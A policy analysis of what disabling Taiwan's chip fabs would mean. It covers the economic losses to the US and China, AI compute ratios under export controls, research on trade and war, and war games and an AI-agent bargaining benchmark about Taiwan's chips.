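China loses a larger share of its output than the United States in all three rows of the table, partly because it has more factories that put chips into finished goods. The war losses are nearly equal in dollars, at roughly two trillion each, because the American economy is about 50% larger than China's. McKinney said in 2021 that China would bear most of the cost of destroying the fabs, but on Bloomberg's figures it would bear between a fifth and a third of the world's loss.

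America's allies would suffer more than America. In the war scenario South Korea loses 23 percent of its output, Japan 14.7 percent and the European Union 10.9 percent. Bloomberg assumes, based on other modern wars, that Taiwan loses 40 percent. South Korea and Japan would therefore have even more reason than Washington to press Taiwan to spare its fabs.

China's chip shortage in the war scenario is smaller than other countries'. Bloomberg assumes that China keeps its own chips instead of exporting them, leaving its factories about 30 percent short, while production elsewhere falls by 65 to 75 percent in the industries that use chips. Lost trade therefore accounts for much of China's damage. If other countries resumed trade with China soon after the war, China might recover before they did.

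Bloomberg's analysts think Apple could lose more than 90 percent of its iPhone sales, while Huawei's Chinese supply chain would give it some protection. Personal computer sales would fall by only 30 to 40 percent, because Intel supplies most of the processors.

Bloomberg's figures may understate American losses. They leave out a Chinese ban on exports of critical minerals and magnets, and Bloomberg Economics warns that a collapse in AI investment could add to the damage. The biggest American technology companies will spend about 670 billion dollars on computing clusters this year, or 2 percent of American output, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Much of this pays for imported equipment, so a drop in spending would reduce American output by a smaller amount.

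### Over five years

These estimates cover a shutdown of the fabs for any reason. In a war, much of the first year's loss would occur even if no one deliberately disabled the fabs, so disabling them would mainly affect how long the shortage lasted. Bloomberg thinks exports might restart within months of a blockade's end if the fabs survived intact.

A rough calculation can compare the losses with and without demolition. If a blockade lasts a year and intact fabs then recover quickly enough for the losses to end with it, China loses 8.9 percent of a year's output and the United States 3.2 percent. If the fabs are demolished, the calculation assumes instead that each country's annual loss falls evenly to zero over five years.

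| | Fabs intact after a year | Fabs demolished | Cost of demolition |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.2% | 9.6% | 6.4 points |
| China | 8.9% | 26.7% | 17.8 points |

The totals are shares of one year's output. They overstate the role of chips, because Bloomberg's estimate of blockade losses includes some caused by tariffs. They also assume that both countries recover at the same speed. China might recover more slowly if new Western fabs served friendly customers first, or more quickly if its own chipmakers expanded.

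On these assumptions, demolishing the fabs would harm China's economy almost three times as much as America's, relative to size. That supports the case for a denial threat, at least against a government that cares mainly about its economy. Demolition would also cost the United States about two trillion dollars more than leaving the fabs alone.

### How much American AI depends on Taiwan

The United States has far more computing power for AI than any other country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Epoch AI's April 2025 survey of about 500 systems, found that about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance was in the United States and 15 percent in China. Much may have changed since then.

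Nearly all of America's new AI chips depend on Taiwan for their silicon, their packaging or both. Other manufacturers could not quickly replace that supply. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reported in May that chip production was already limiting how fast companies could add computing power, and that new capacity takes years to build.

Epoch AI measures computing power in "H100-equivalents", after an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. It estimates that Nvidia will produce about 23 million of them in 2026. If American data centers get three-quarters of that, in line with their share in 2025, the United States would lose at least 17 million in a year without Taiwan's fabs. The actual loss would be higher because Nvidia's output is growing quickly and Google, Amazon and AMD also use TSMC.

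### How many AI chips China makes itself

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's, and it makes fewer of them. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese firms are only beginning to make in quantity. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month for advanced processors at the end of 2025 and should reach 80,000 in 2027. CXMT, China's main memory maker, was using about 5,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that this will reach 55,000 by the end of 2027.

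Some of Huawei's chips also depended on Taiwan. Engineers who took apart its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through another company, Sophgo, in breach of US export controls. Epoch AI estimates that about two-fifths of Huawei's 2026 output, measured in computing power, uses stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and expects the stockpile to run out this year.

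With only Chinese memory, Huawei might produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, it could make 12 to 18 million in 2030. How China would fare after a stoppage depends heavily on which forecast is more accurate.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the computing power of a Huawei data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much electricity the buildings could use, then used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips were probably inside. They arrived at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is one of the largest AI data centers in China, but Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, has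 about 14 times as much computing power.

Most of Horinger's chips are Ascend 910Cs, so even this symbol of Chinese self-reliance probably contains many Taiwanese processors. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach about 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when a new building opens with Huawei's next generation of chips.

### How far export controls reach

China also uses American-designed chips, which come from the same fabs in Taiwan. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

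Chinese companies also get access to chips by renting them in foreign data centers. In October 2026 the Russian technology site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that they would rent about 1 million H100-equivalents that year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. American guidance in June had confirmed that exporters need a license to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned firms anywhere in the world, but it did not address foreign companies that own the chips and rent them out.

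A rule that took effect on November 19 is meant to close that gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license to ship advanced chips to data centers that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. They also need one for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. The rule also makes it harder for foundries such as TSMC to take orders from chip designers that Washington has not approved. Huawei got its wafers in 2024 through such orders.

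Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, estimates how US controls on China's access to AI chips affect the American lead in computing power. It measures the lead as the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to all that is available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. If Washington lets Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies, the ratio peaks at 7 in 2027. If it enforces the controls strictly and stops H200 exports, the ratio rises from 6 to 12. Rhodium thinks a muddled policy between the two is most likely.

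### Who loses more computing power

The earlier race example can be roughly reworked with these real figures. Suppose the United States has 17 million H100-equivalents and China has 3 million, in line with Rhodium's starting ratio of 6. A war stops the fabs at the start of 2027, and China loses the 1 million it rents abroad. After that, the United States adds none, while China adds 1 million a year from its own factories or, in Epoch AI's optimistic case for China's chip industry, 12 to 18 million in 2030 alone.

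The table shows how many times more computing power the United States would have. The first two rows are Rhodium's forecasts.

| Situation | End of 2027 | End of 2030, weak Chinese output | End of 2030, strong Chinese output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabs run, looser controls | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Fabs run, strict controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |
| Fabs stop | 5.7 | 2.8 | 1 or less |

In the first year, the United States would lose at least 17 million new H100-equivalents. China would lose the 1 million it rents, the further 1.8 million it hoped to rent, and any H200s it expected to buy. But if the November rule works, China will lose most of this anyway, so its AI companies would lose little more if the fabs stopped.

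China could therefore gain much more from stopping the fabs if export controls are strict. This would cut the American lead in 2027 from 7 times to 5.7 under looser controls and from 12 times to 5.7 under strict ones, a fall nearly five times as large. These figures support McKinney's and Thompson's worry that controls weaken China's reasons to leave the fabs alone.

By the end of 2031, after five years, the American lead would shrink to about 2.4 times if Chinese output were weak. If Chinese output were strong, China could catch up by 2030. But the calculation favors China because it leaves out every American chip made before 2026 and every chip that Nvidia did not design. If the United States actually started with 30 million H100-equivalents and China with 5 million, China would still be behind in 2030 even with strong output. The West would also rebuild, and if it restored a quarter of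 this year's American supply from 2029, the lead at the end of 2030 would be 4.3 times instead of 2.8 with weak Chinese output.

China's strong case also assumes that its own chip factories would come through the war undamaged and keep getting foreign equipment.

### Both sides lose, and China may still gain ground

All the estimates of national output support the view that both sides would lose. China would lose about a tenth of its economy in the first year and, over five years, probably a larger share than the United States. Its AI developers would also have less computing power. They still prefer Western chips when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese ones is less reliable. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek could not finish training a model on Huawei's chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's.

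The case that China would gain ground rests on the ratio of American to Chinese computing power. The figures make it fairly clear that the American lead would end up much smaller than if the fabs kept running. The lead would shrink most if export controls were strict, and would end up smallest if Chinese chipmakers did well. But China would still be well behind for several years and the economic loss would be immediate, so Beijing would have to want a smaller American lead in 2030 badly enough to accept a depression in 2027.

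## Studies of supply chains and war across many countries

A war over Taiwan would hurt both sides badly, but governments have often gone to war despite losses they could foresee. Political scientists and economists have looked across many countries for evidence that trade deters governments from going to war. Some also ask whether an attacker is less likely to invade for something it could not use afterwards, which bears directly on the fabs.

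### Whether conquest pays

Liberman argued in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that a ruthless occupier can profit from an industrial society by crushing opposition and forcing people to cooperate. He drew on five occupations, including Nazi rule in Western Europe and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. Brooks replied in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (1999) that countries that are easy to conquer are probably also easy to exploit, so these cases make occupation look too profitable. The Soviet case, the only one after 1945, seems to have been a burden, since a 1988 report put subsidies to the Eastern European allies at 17 billion dollars a year. Brooks thought rich countries had become less worth conquering as companies spread production across borders and relied more on skilled staff. Machines that a conqueror carries home are worth less without the workers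 trained to run them, and investors hesitate to fund new products under a ruler who may confiscate the profits.

Another political scientist, Dale Copeland, argues that leaders' expectations about future trade matter more than how much they trade now. In Pham and Scholten's summary of his theory, trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect continued access to markets and resources, and a heavily dependent country that expects to lose access may go to war. Japan's decision to attack after it lost American oil fits this theory well. By the same reasoning, selling chips to China would do more for peace if Beijing expected the sales to continue, but that is hard for Beijing to expect when Washington keeps changing the rules.

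Liberman's accounts leave out the cost of the war and any sanctions by other countries. That makes his findings less useful for fabs, which depend on foreign parts and service. His evidence that occupiers can make people work supports the worry that a captor could force TSMC's engineers to cooperate, but it gives no reason to think ASML would keep sending parts.

### Inputs that a conqueror cannot take

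Pham and Scholten, building on Brooks, argue that deterrence depends less on how much countries trade than on whether an attacker could capture what it wants. Russia could hope to take Ukraine's farmland and gas along with the territory, and Japan could hope to take the oil of the East Indies. In a global value chain, companies in several countries each supply a necessary part, so an attacker cannot capture production this way. They argue that a country exporting 10 billion dollars of ordinary steel is more exposed to attack than one exporting 1 billion dollars of lithography optics that nobody else can make.

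They call the network around TSMC a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields together. In this comparison, TSMC is only one of the soldiers, and its foreign suppliers are the rest.

*Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026) tests the general claim by examining all international crises and whether they escalated. It uses qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), which Ide and Mello describe in *QCA in International Relations* (2022) as a rapidly emerging method in international relations. The researcher records which conditions each case meets, then looks for combinations of conditions shared by cases with the same outcome. The four crises below are invented to show how the method works.

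| Crisis | Heavy trade | Key inputs come from elsewhere | Attacker expects an easy win | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Settled |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | Settled |
| C | Yes | No | Yes | War |
| D | No | No | Yes | War |

Crises A and B both ended peacefully, so the prospect of an easy win made no difference when trade was heavy and the key inputs came from elsewhere. Crises C and D both led to war, so heavy trade did not prevent war when the attacker could capture what it wanted and expected to win easily. A and C differ only in where the inputs came from, but A ended peacefully and C led to war. Pham and Scholten's theory predicts this pattern.

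Pham and Scholten concluded from the real crises that global value chains promote peace on the whole, and that bringing production home can make war more likely. They illustrated the mechanism with the chip industry and relations between Taipei, Beijing and Washington.

The crisis comparison is better evidence than the chip case, because China has not invaded Taiwan under any arrangement of the chip industry, and there are many other possible reasons for that. But hardly any past crisis was about a chip factory. Companies have also spread production mostly among countries that were already on good terms, so value chains and peace could occur together even if neither caused the other. QCA cannot rule this out, because it finds conditions that occur together without showing which one caused the outcome. Its results can also change with where the researcher draws the line between heavy and light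 trade.

Russia invaded Ukraine even though its industry depended on Western chips and it could not capture their makers. This is some evidence against a broader version of the argument.

### Better evidence about cause, but only for trade in general

A study by the economist Ling Feng and colleagues is better at separating cause from correlation. One of the study's authors helped write *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS that explains the method. Cheaper air freight from the 1960s onwards helped some pairs of countries much more than others because of geography. Goods going from Lithuania to Iraq travel 14,000 kilometers by sea but less than 3,000 by air, while Germany and Norway already had a short sea route. Politics did not decide which pairs gained, so the researchers could treat the extra trade almost as an experiment.

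Feng and colleagues estimated that doubling the trade between two countries cuts their chance of military conflict by about 30 percent. They got a similar result using the 1985 opening of Soviet airspace, which shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia. The largest effects were in East and Southeast Asia.

This suggests that the amount of trade matters, though Pham and Scholten give it less weight. The two findings may be compatible, because the goods that switched to air freight were presumably light and valuable, such as electronic parts, which often belong to value chains. The estimate is only a rough guide for Taiwan because it is an average over many pairs of countries, few of which have a dispute as serious as the one between Beijing and Taipei.

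### Doing by policy what supply chains do already

Pham and Scholten think the structure of the supply chain already lowers China's chance of capturing working fabs, which is what a denial threat is meant to do deliberately. Their argument therefore supports Sacks's view that a threat to demolish the fabs would add little. Unlike a threat, the supply chain also cannot be set off by accident, and it does not require anyone to tell the Taiwanese that their factories might be blown up.

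But suppliers and their governments would have to keep refusing to supply a captured fab, and they might not do so for long. Yildirim and Chatagnier (2025), in *Global value chain trade and sanction bypass*, examined American exports from 1995 to 2019 and found that parts and components made up a larger share when the buyer was under American sanctions. Exporters classify their own goods, and many parts have both permitted and forbidden uses. The Russian army reportedly repaired tanks with chips from dishwashers and refrigerators.

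The pattern fits their view that companies use parts to get around sanctions, though it could also appear if sanctions cut sales of finished goods more than sales of parts. Whoever seized TSMC's fabs would probably find ordinary pumps, valves and chemicals easiest to get. Parts for EUV machines would be much harder to get, because ASML knows all its customers.

Threats could also weaken the supply chain's effect over time. Pham and Scholten argue that each time Washington uses the chain as a weapon, China has more reason to stop depending on it. Repeating a denial threat for years would add to that reason, though perhaps not by much, since export controls already push China to replace foreign suppliers. Pham and Scholten recommend limiting the controls to technology with direct military uses and setting conditions for lifting them.

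Their warning about onshoring depends on a different argument from the one they tested. Building fabs in Arizona would not make TSMC's fabs in Taiwan easier to capture and run, because the Taiwanese fabs would still need Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals. Pham and Scholten fear that the United States would be less willing to defend Taiwan if it had enough chips of its own, as the second version of the silicon shield implies. They therefore accept a TSMC plant in Arizona, which leaves the suppliers spread among allies, but object to moving the whole chain to the United States.

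### A model in which less trade makes war more likely

Mayer, Mejean and Thoenig (2025), in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, found another way onshoring could be dangerous. They combined a model of world trade with a model of two governments bargaining over a dispute, and applied it to the United States and China.

In their model, each leader privately knows how much a war would hurt. The leader with more to lose has to make a concession to keep the peace, so both have a reason to pretend that they could bear a war easily. If both exaggerate too much, no deal seems possible and the talks collapse into war. When a war would be very harmful to both, there is a lot of room for bluffing before this happens. Less trade reduces the harm, so the same bluffing becomes more dangerous. The formula for the chance of a settlement is

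((US loss + Chinese loss) / N)²

Each country's losses are a share of its consumption, and N measures how unsure each side is about what war would mean for the other. If the losses add up to N or more, the two sides always settle.

Mayer and colleagues assumed that a war would cut each country's output by 13 percent. The estimated American loss from a war with China peaked at 14.4 percent of consumption in 2014, and trade accounted for only about 1.3 points of that. In the mid-1990s China had more to lose and was conceding the equivalent of 0.2 percent of American consumption to keep the peace. That concession had disappeared by 2015 because the United States had come to depend more on Chinese goods.

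They then simulated a 25 percent rise in the cost of selling Chinese goods to the United States. American imports from China fell to about a third of their earlier level, and the chance of a peaceful settlement fell from 100 percent to about 97 percent. A rounded example shows why. If each country would lose 14.4 percent, their losses total 28.8, and settlement is only just certain if N is also 28.8. If each loss falls to 14.2, the chance becomes (28.4/28.8)², or 97 percent.

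In this model, the best American tariff on China would be 13 percent if the risk of war were ignored, but taking that risk into account lowers it to 8 percent. Cutting trade would reduce the harm the United States suffers in a war and strengthen its position in talks, but these benefits outweigh the added risk of war only if war is already fairly likely. Decoupling has a net geopolitical benefit only when the chance of settling a dispute is 70 percent or lower, and the best tariff reaches 13 percent only when that chance is below 60 percent.

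Pham and Scholten accept a similar condition. They assume that the risk of war is spread fairly evenly over the coming years, and concede that someone who expects war soon might prefer a technological lead now. Much of the disagreement over onshoring may therefore depend on how likely people think war is in the next few years.

The direction of Mayer and colleagues' result is more reliable than its size. They could not measure N, so they chose a value that made settlement certain in 2018, and they suggest that intelligence agencies could supply a better one. The size also depends on the assumed war damage. If fighting stayed around Taiwan and each side lost only 4.4 percent of consumption, with N again set so that settlement was just certain, the same 0.2-point fall in each side's loss would reduce the chance of settlement to 91 percent.

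### What the model implies for threats and new fabs

Mayer and colleagues did not study chips separately, and neither they nor Pham and Scholten observed a denial threat. But if the model is right, the formula can show what such a threat would do. Suppose new American fabs reduced the American loss from a war by 1 point. The total would fall from 28.8 to 27.8, and the chance of settlement would fall to 93 percent. A denial threat that added 1 point to China's expected loss would bring the chance of settlement back to 100 percent. China would then have more to lose than the United States, and would on average have to concede something worth 1 percent of consumption. The example leaves out Taiwan, which would bear the greatest loss and takes no part in the talks.

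In one extension of the model, the winner of the war takes a prize that both sides want. This does not change the chance of settlement, because whatever one side gains the other loses. If the defenders disabled the fabs, however, neither side would get them, so the combined loss from war would rise and, by the model's logic, settlement would become more likely. In another extension, one side's leader gains personally from fighting, which makes settlement less likely and forces the other side to concede more. If Cliff is right that leaders in Beijing have staked their legitimacy on recovering Taiwan, this version may be closer to reality, and a threat to the fabs would also have to outweigh that personal gain.

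The model also leaves out how the balance of power changes over time. Its leaders fight because they misjudge each other, never because they expect to be weaker later. It therefore omits a risk of fast onshoring, which could give a government a reason to attack before its position weakens. Better communication between the governments would not remove that reason.

Other economists think that cutting trade can deter an attack. In ESSEC Business School's *Economic Decoupling and National Interest*, Damien Besancenot and Radu Vranceanu studied two superpowers with closely linked economies and a dispute over territory. They adapted a standard game about a company trying to keep a competitor out of its market. In such games, the company's threat to fight is more believable if it has arranged its business beforehand so that it would lose little by fighting. Likewise, a United States that could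 manage without Taiwan's chips would lose less by defending the island, so Beijing would have more reason to expect it to fight. Martin and colleagues made much the same case for onshoring.

The two models reach different results partly because war starts for different reasons in each. In one, talks fail because both sides bluff, and in the other, an attacker strikes because it expects the defender to back down. Washington will not say whether it would defend Taiwan, so the second danger is real. Moving chip production to the United States might reduce that danger, but only if Americans still cared who controlled the island once they no longer needed its chips.

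## What players do in war games about Taiwan's chips

In a war game, people play governments, armies or companies and make decisions in an invented crisis. A tabletop exercise is a simpler kind that usually lasts a few hours, with a facilitator who tells the players the results of their decisions. Games can reveal moves that planners overlooked or disagreements between allies. They are a poor guide to what real leaders would do, because the players risk nothing and the designers decide which moves are possible.

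The best-known war games about Taiwan focus on the fighting. CSIS published the results of one in January 2023, in which Taiwan, the United States and Japan defeated a Chinese landing in most scenarios but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. According to DIGITIMES, Richard Chen, a retired admiral who once commanded Taiwan's navy, complained that the game left out industry and energy. A few other games have focused mainly on the chip factories.

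### Whether China went for the fabs

Chinese teams invaded Taiwan for its chips in Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about a race to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each two-year turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI projects, and can keep its choices secret. The facilitator then determines the results, sometimes by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

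In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan and took TSMC's factories, mainly to gain an advantage in computing power. This set Western AI companies back because they could get chips only from plants elsewhere. In some games China also got the captured factories running and increased its own computing power. But events in Taiwan rarely decided the outcome. Blockades and other interruptions to the chip supply slowed AI research without stopping it and made the world less stable.

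These invasions are some evidence that an AI race could make the fabs a reason to attack. They don't show whether the Chinese teams wanted the fabs for themselves or wanted to keep the chips from the Americans, because taking the fabs achieved both. A threat to disable the fabs could discourage only invasions meant to gain them. The games also allowed China to restart captured fabs, which would be much harder in reality. Players who expected the fabs to stop working might have invaded less often.

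In quite a few games, the side that was behind in AI attacked to stop the leader from finishing. *The Manhattan Trap* cites this as evidence that a race to superintelligence could lead to war. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the example of a cyber operation by China and Tencent against Alphabet's AI project, not an attack on chip factories. That makes sense late in a race, when destroying factories would work too slowly. The rules may have encouraged such attacks. Each team has conditions for winning, so a team about to lose on the last turn gives up little by attacking, while a real government would have to live with the war afterwards.

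These findings all come from the recollections of three people who helped design the game, ran it and wrote about it. They had filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Each reread their own notes and listed the patterns they remembered, and a fourth author helped group the lists. They acknowledge that their own views may have influenced both the stories and the findings. "Around a third" is therefore an impression, and if "most recent" meant the last 12 games, a third would be four invasions. Most players already knew something about AI, and many came from groups concerned about its risks. Nearly half of the games were held in Britain, and none of the in-person games were in China.

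The Chinese team behaved differently in a game that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) ran online in April 2021. In the game, described in CNAS's *When the Chips Are Down* (2022), 30 people from government, industry and civil society played the governments of China, Taiwan and the United States. The scenario began in January 2025 and lasted four one-year turns. At the start, corrupted computer code stopped three TSMC plants for two months, and nobody knew whether it was an accident or a cyberattack. The teams chose diplomatic, economic, military and other actions, each with a target and an intended effect. CNAS staff judged how these actions changed chip output and demand, the health of companies, each country's technology and public opinion.

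Zafar reports in *TSMC Chip Production Disrupted For Two Months In Imaginary Simulation Studying Competition* that the Chinese team bought stakes in TSMC and ASML to get better access to chips. It also used access to China's market as a reward, recruited foreign talent and restricted imports of Taiwanese farm goods. It used military power only to support these efforts or to distract from its long-term plans.

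CNAS designed the game to explore what China could do without starting a war, so it provides little evidence about whether Beijing would invade for the fabs. But it suggests ways China could gain influence over the chip industry that a threat to demolish the fabs would not deter. CNAS ran the game only once and treats the result as one possible future.

### What players did when the chips stopped

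Martin and colleagues finished work on their RAND exercise in August 2022 and published it in March 2023. The players came from the US executive branch, Congress, and industries that use chips. RAND's facilitators had written China's and Taiwan's moves in advance, so nobody played either one. The three groups of players met separately to choose their responses and then compared them. The facilitators judged whether the responses would work. The rules excluded war because RAND wanted to study economic and diplomatic choices.

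Both scenarios begin in 2025, when China demands unification, inspects all cargo to and from Taiwan, and bans it from selling advanced chips to the United States. In the peaceful scenario, Taiwan gives in after a year, and China takes over TSMC's fabs without interrupting production. Skilled workers then start to leave, and the American players have to decide what to do.

Officials saw a serious threat to national security and wanted to act at once to protect American technology. The industry players wanted to keep buying from the same factories, and thought hasty action by Washington was a bigger risk to their business than Chinese ownership. They also opposed making it easier for Taiwanese engineers to emigrate, because they wanted a stable workforce in Taiwan.

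This is a reason to doubt that foreign companies would cut off a captured fab. The players represented companies that use chips, not the toolmakers whose parts and service would matter most, and they might have felt differently after an invasion. But chip users would probably be among those pressing governments to let the toolmakers resume work.

In the contested scenario, Taiwan refuses to unify but does not try to break the quarantine by force. It asks the United States not to intervene, sends foreign troops home and stops selling advanced chips to anyone, hoping to appease Beijing. China responds by cutting off most of Taiwan's fuel imports. Basic services continue, but chip production stops. Taiwan then threatens to destroy its chip factories if China invades.

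This time officials and industry agreed that the government would have to ration the remaining chips. Some players suggested stockpiling or recycling chips, but Martin and colleagues considered this unrealistic, because designers make each advanced chip for a specific product. The players were left with three bad options:

- accept China's demands and effectively abandon Taiwan's autonomy
- support Taiwan and accept years of economic depression while building other sources of chips
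- go to war, which the rules did not allow

RAND wrote the denial threat into the scenario and did not run the same scenario without it. No team played China either, so the game could not test whether the threat would deter Beijing. But the scenario does suggest a weakness in threatening to destroy the fabs only if China invades. China was already stopping the fabs by cutting off fuel, and could restart them by letting the fuel through. The threat would give Beijing a reason to continue the quarantine rather than invade. It would also leave Washington a reason to stop supporting Taiwan, since the fabs could reopen under Chinese control if Taiwan gave in without a fight. Threatening to destroy the fabs if Taiwan surrendered to a quarantine as well would remove Washington's reason, but Taiwan's leaders would be even less likely to carry out that threat.

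More recent exercises also suggest that a blockade could stop the fabs without anyone attacking them. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington (FDD 2025) ran the Energy Siege exercise, in which China cuts Taiwan's supply of liquefied natural gas to a trickle. This halves grid capacity, and Taiwan's leaders eventually have to choose between powering chipmakers and powering hospitals, schools and homes. If they cut off the chipmakers, production of most of the world's advanced chips stops. For chip buyers this would be much like fab denial, although Taiwan could restart the fabs once the gas returned.

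CSIS's *Report Launch* describes a newer CSIS game about a blockade. Players made decisions in weekly turns covering 20 weeks, and analysts used models to work out the effects. The analysts also calculated that if nothing got through the blockade, and Taiwan had moved from coal and nuclear power towards renewable energy and gas, its electricity supply would fall to 20 percent of normal by the eighth week.

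A blockade would eventually leave fabs short of materials too. In 2023 Chen organized a tabletop exercise in Taiwan, with military and civilian specialists, on how the chip industry would cope. Some of the chemicals and gases that fabs use have expiry dates, and the participants thought production could stop if the blockade lasted more than three months. A shortage of natural gas for power stations would probably stop the fabs first.

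The participants in the 2023 exercise wanted the government to protect the industry's staff, equipment and materials, so that Taiwan could restart or rebuild the fabs after a conflict. They expected customers for advanced chips to return as long as the fighting had not damaged TSMC's production capacity. A remote lock, unlike demolition, would leave a quick restart possible.

### Where the players wanted new fabs

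In the CNAS game, the American team tried to persuade Taiwan to share technology and build leading-edge fabs abroad. The talks failed and strained relations between the two governments. The Taiwanese team wanted to keep leading-edge production at home and make the United States more dependent on Taiwan. Zafar quotes CNAS's comparison with the Persian Gulf, where the United States offered protection in return for oil. The Taiwanese team also tried to make China more dependent on TSMC, which would give Taipei some leverage and give Beijing a reason not to develop its own industry.

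The American team also wanted to bring Taiwan's chip engineers to safety in the United States, but the Taiwanese team resisted because it feared a brain drain, according to *How the computer chip shortage could incite a US conflict with China* (2022). Becca Wasser, who helped design the game, said that whatever the Americans tried to do alone "really fell flat". Taiwanese resistance is a problem for the broken nest plan, which relies on both governments agreeing to an evacuation. Taiwan might accept one once an invasion had begun, but the two governments would have to plan it in peacetime, when Taipei has more reason to worry about losing its engineers permanently.

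Taiwanese specialists disagree about how much chip production to move abroad. Participants in the 2023 exercise suggested that chipmakers build some strategic capacity overseas as a backup. They also thought Taiwanese companies could use their government contacts in other countries to negotiate a shorter blockade. After another exercise in March 2024, the organizers recommended a law to keep advanced chip design and manufacturing in Taiwan. They worried that foreign governments were building alternatives to Taiwan's chips and that a shortage of green electricity was pushing companies abroad. *2025 Regional Security TTX* (Chen and Liu, 2025) describes a third exercise, which tested Taiwan's response to growing Chinese hostility in March 2025.

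Most players in RAND's exercise did not realize how long it takes to build fabs. Martin and colleagues estimated separately from the exercise that replacing Taiwan's capacity would take two to five years. That covers building and equipping the fabs, but they wrote that creating a workforce to run one might take a generation. Two years therefore looks very optimistic unless experienced Taiwanese engineers could move to the new plants. Martin and colleagues thought China could probably build faster, but did not study how long it would need to copy Western tools.

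AI agents have also played a game about chips. In *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), 13 agents played governments, companies and other groups affected by the American chip export controls of 2022. Each agent received a record of what its party had done and wanted. The agents first spent ten rounds trying to persuade one another. They changed position once in 370 opportunities when they ran on the language model DeepSeek-V3, and 13 times in 390 when they ran on Qwen2.5-72B.

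In another version, the agents proposed joint projects, which the others could accept, reject or amend. They made 77 agreements in six rounds, none of which included both an American and a Chinese party. Two rival blocs formed. The Western bloc planned a fab in Arizona that would be closed to China, and a packaging line shared by the United States and Taiwan. The Chinese bloc planned a $50 billion national chip fund and a $20 billion fund for AI chips. Taiwan's agent supported keeping the export controls because Taiwan's silicon shield depends on its fabs staying indispensable. When the instructions required the agents to include a rival, 37 of 72 agreements included parties from both blocs, though the parties still would not trade the most advanced technology.

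This result is weak evidence about what governments would do. Le and colleagues say that it depended on the instructions. The models may also have been partly repeating history, because they learned from text written up to about 2024 and TSMC was already building its Arizona plant in 2022. In the benchmark's wider tests, agents that talked to one another for three rounds scored 0.70 out of 1 at predicting whether a policy would help or harm each party, while a single model that considered all the parties at once scored 0.77.

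### How the games compare

| Game | Seizing the fabs | Attacking early | Building fabs elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | China takes them without a fight in one scripted scenario | The rules exclude war | American players find that it takes too long to help in a crisis |
| Intelligence Rising | China invades in about a third of recent games | The side behind in AI often attacks | Chinese teams sometimes invest in their own chipmaking |
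| CNAS | China buys stakes in companies instead | The game stays below the threshold of war | The United States asks and Taiwan refuses |
| GPS-Bench | The agents bargain over trade policy | The agents bargain over trade policy | Two rival blocs form |

Intelligence Rising is the only one of the four games in which players could choose to invade, so the games disagree about seizure mostly because their rules differ. All the evidence about early attacks also comes from that game. The players who attacked early feared the leader's AI, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not describe anyone rushing to Taiwan because the defenders were about to disable the fabs. The games therefore offer some support for the preventive motive and almost none for the preemptive one.

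The results on onshoring are more consistent. American players wanted other sources of chips, while the Taiwanese team in the CNAS game and Taiwan's agent in GPS-Bench both wanted Taiwan to remain indispensable. But these results are not fully independent, because the language models had probably been trained on a lot of text about the silicon shield.

### A game that would test the threat

None of these exercises compared a crisis in which Taiwan had made a denial threat with the same crisis without one. To do that, researchers would have to run one scenario many times and change only the threat. Specialists in Chinese politics and military planning would play Beijing, and separate teams would play Taiwan, the United States, and TSMC and its suppliers. Before each game, a random draw would decide whether Taiwan had publicly threatened to destroy the fabs. In a third version, the threat could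 be to lock the fabs remotely instead of destroying them.

Before play began, the facilitators would fix the chance of capturing working fabs and the time needed to restart them, because they might otherwise decide these differently in games with a threat. The Chinese team would get only a rough estimate of both. Taiwan's team would be free to break its promise, because whether it would carry out the threat is part of the question. Play would continue for several turns after any war, and nobody would know which turn was the last, so that players had to live with a ruined industry or an occupied island.

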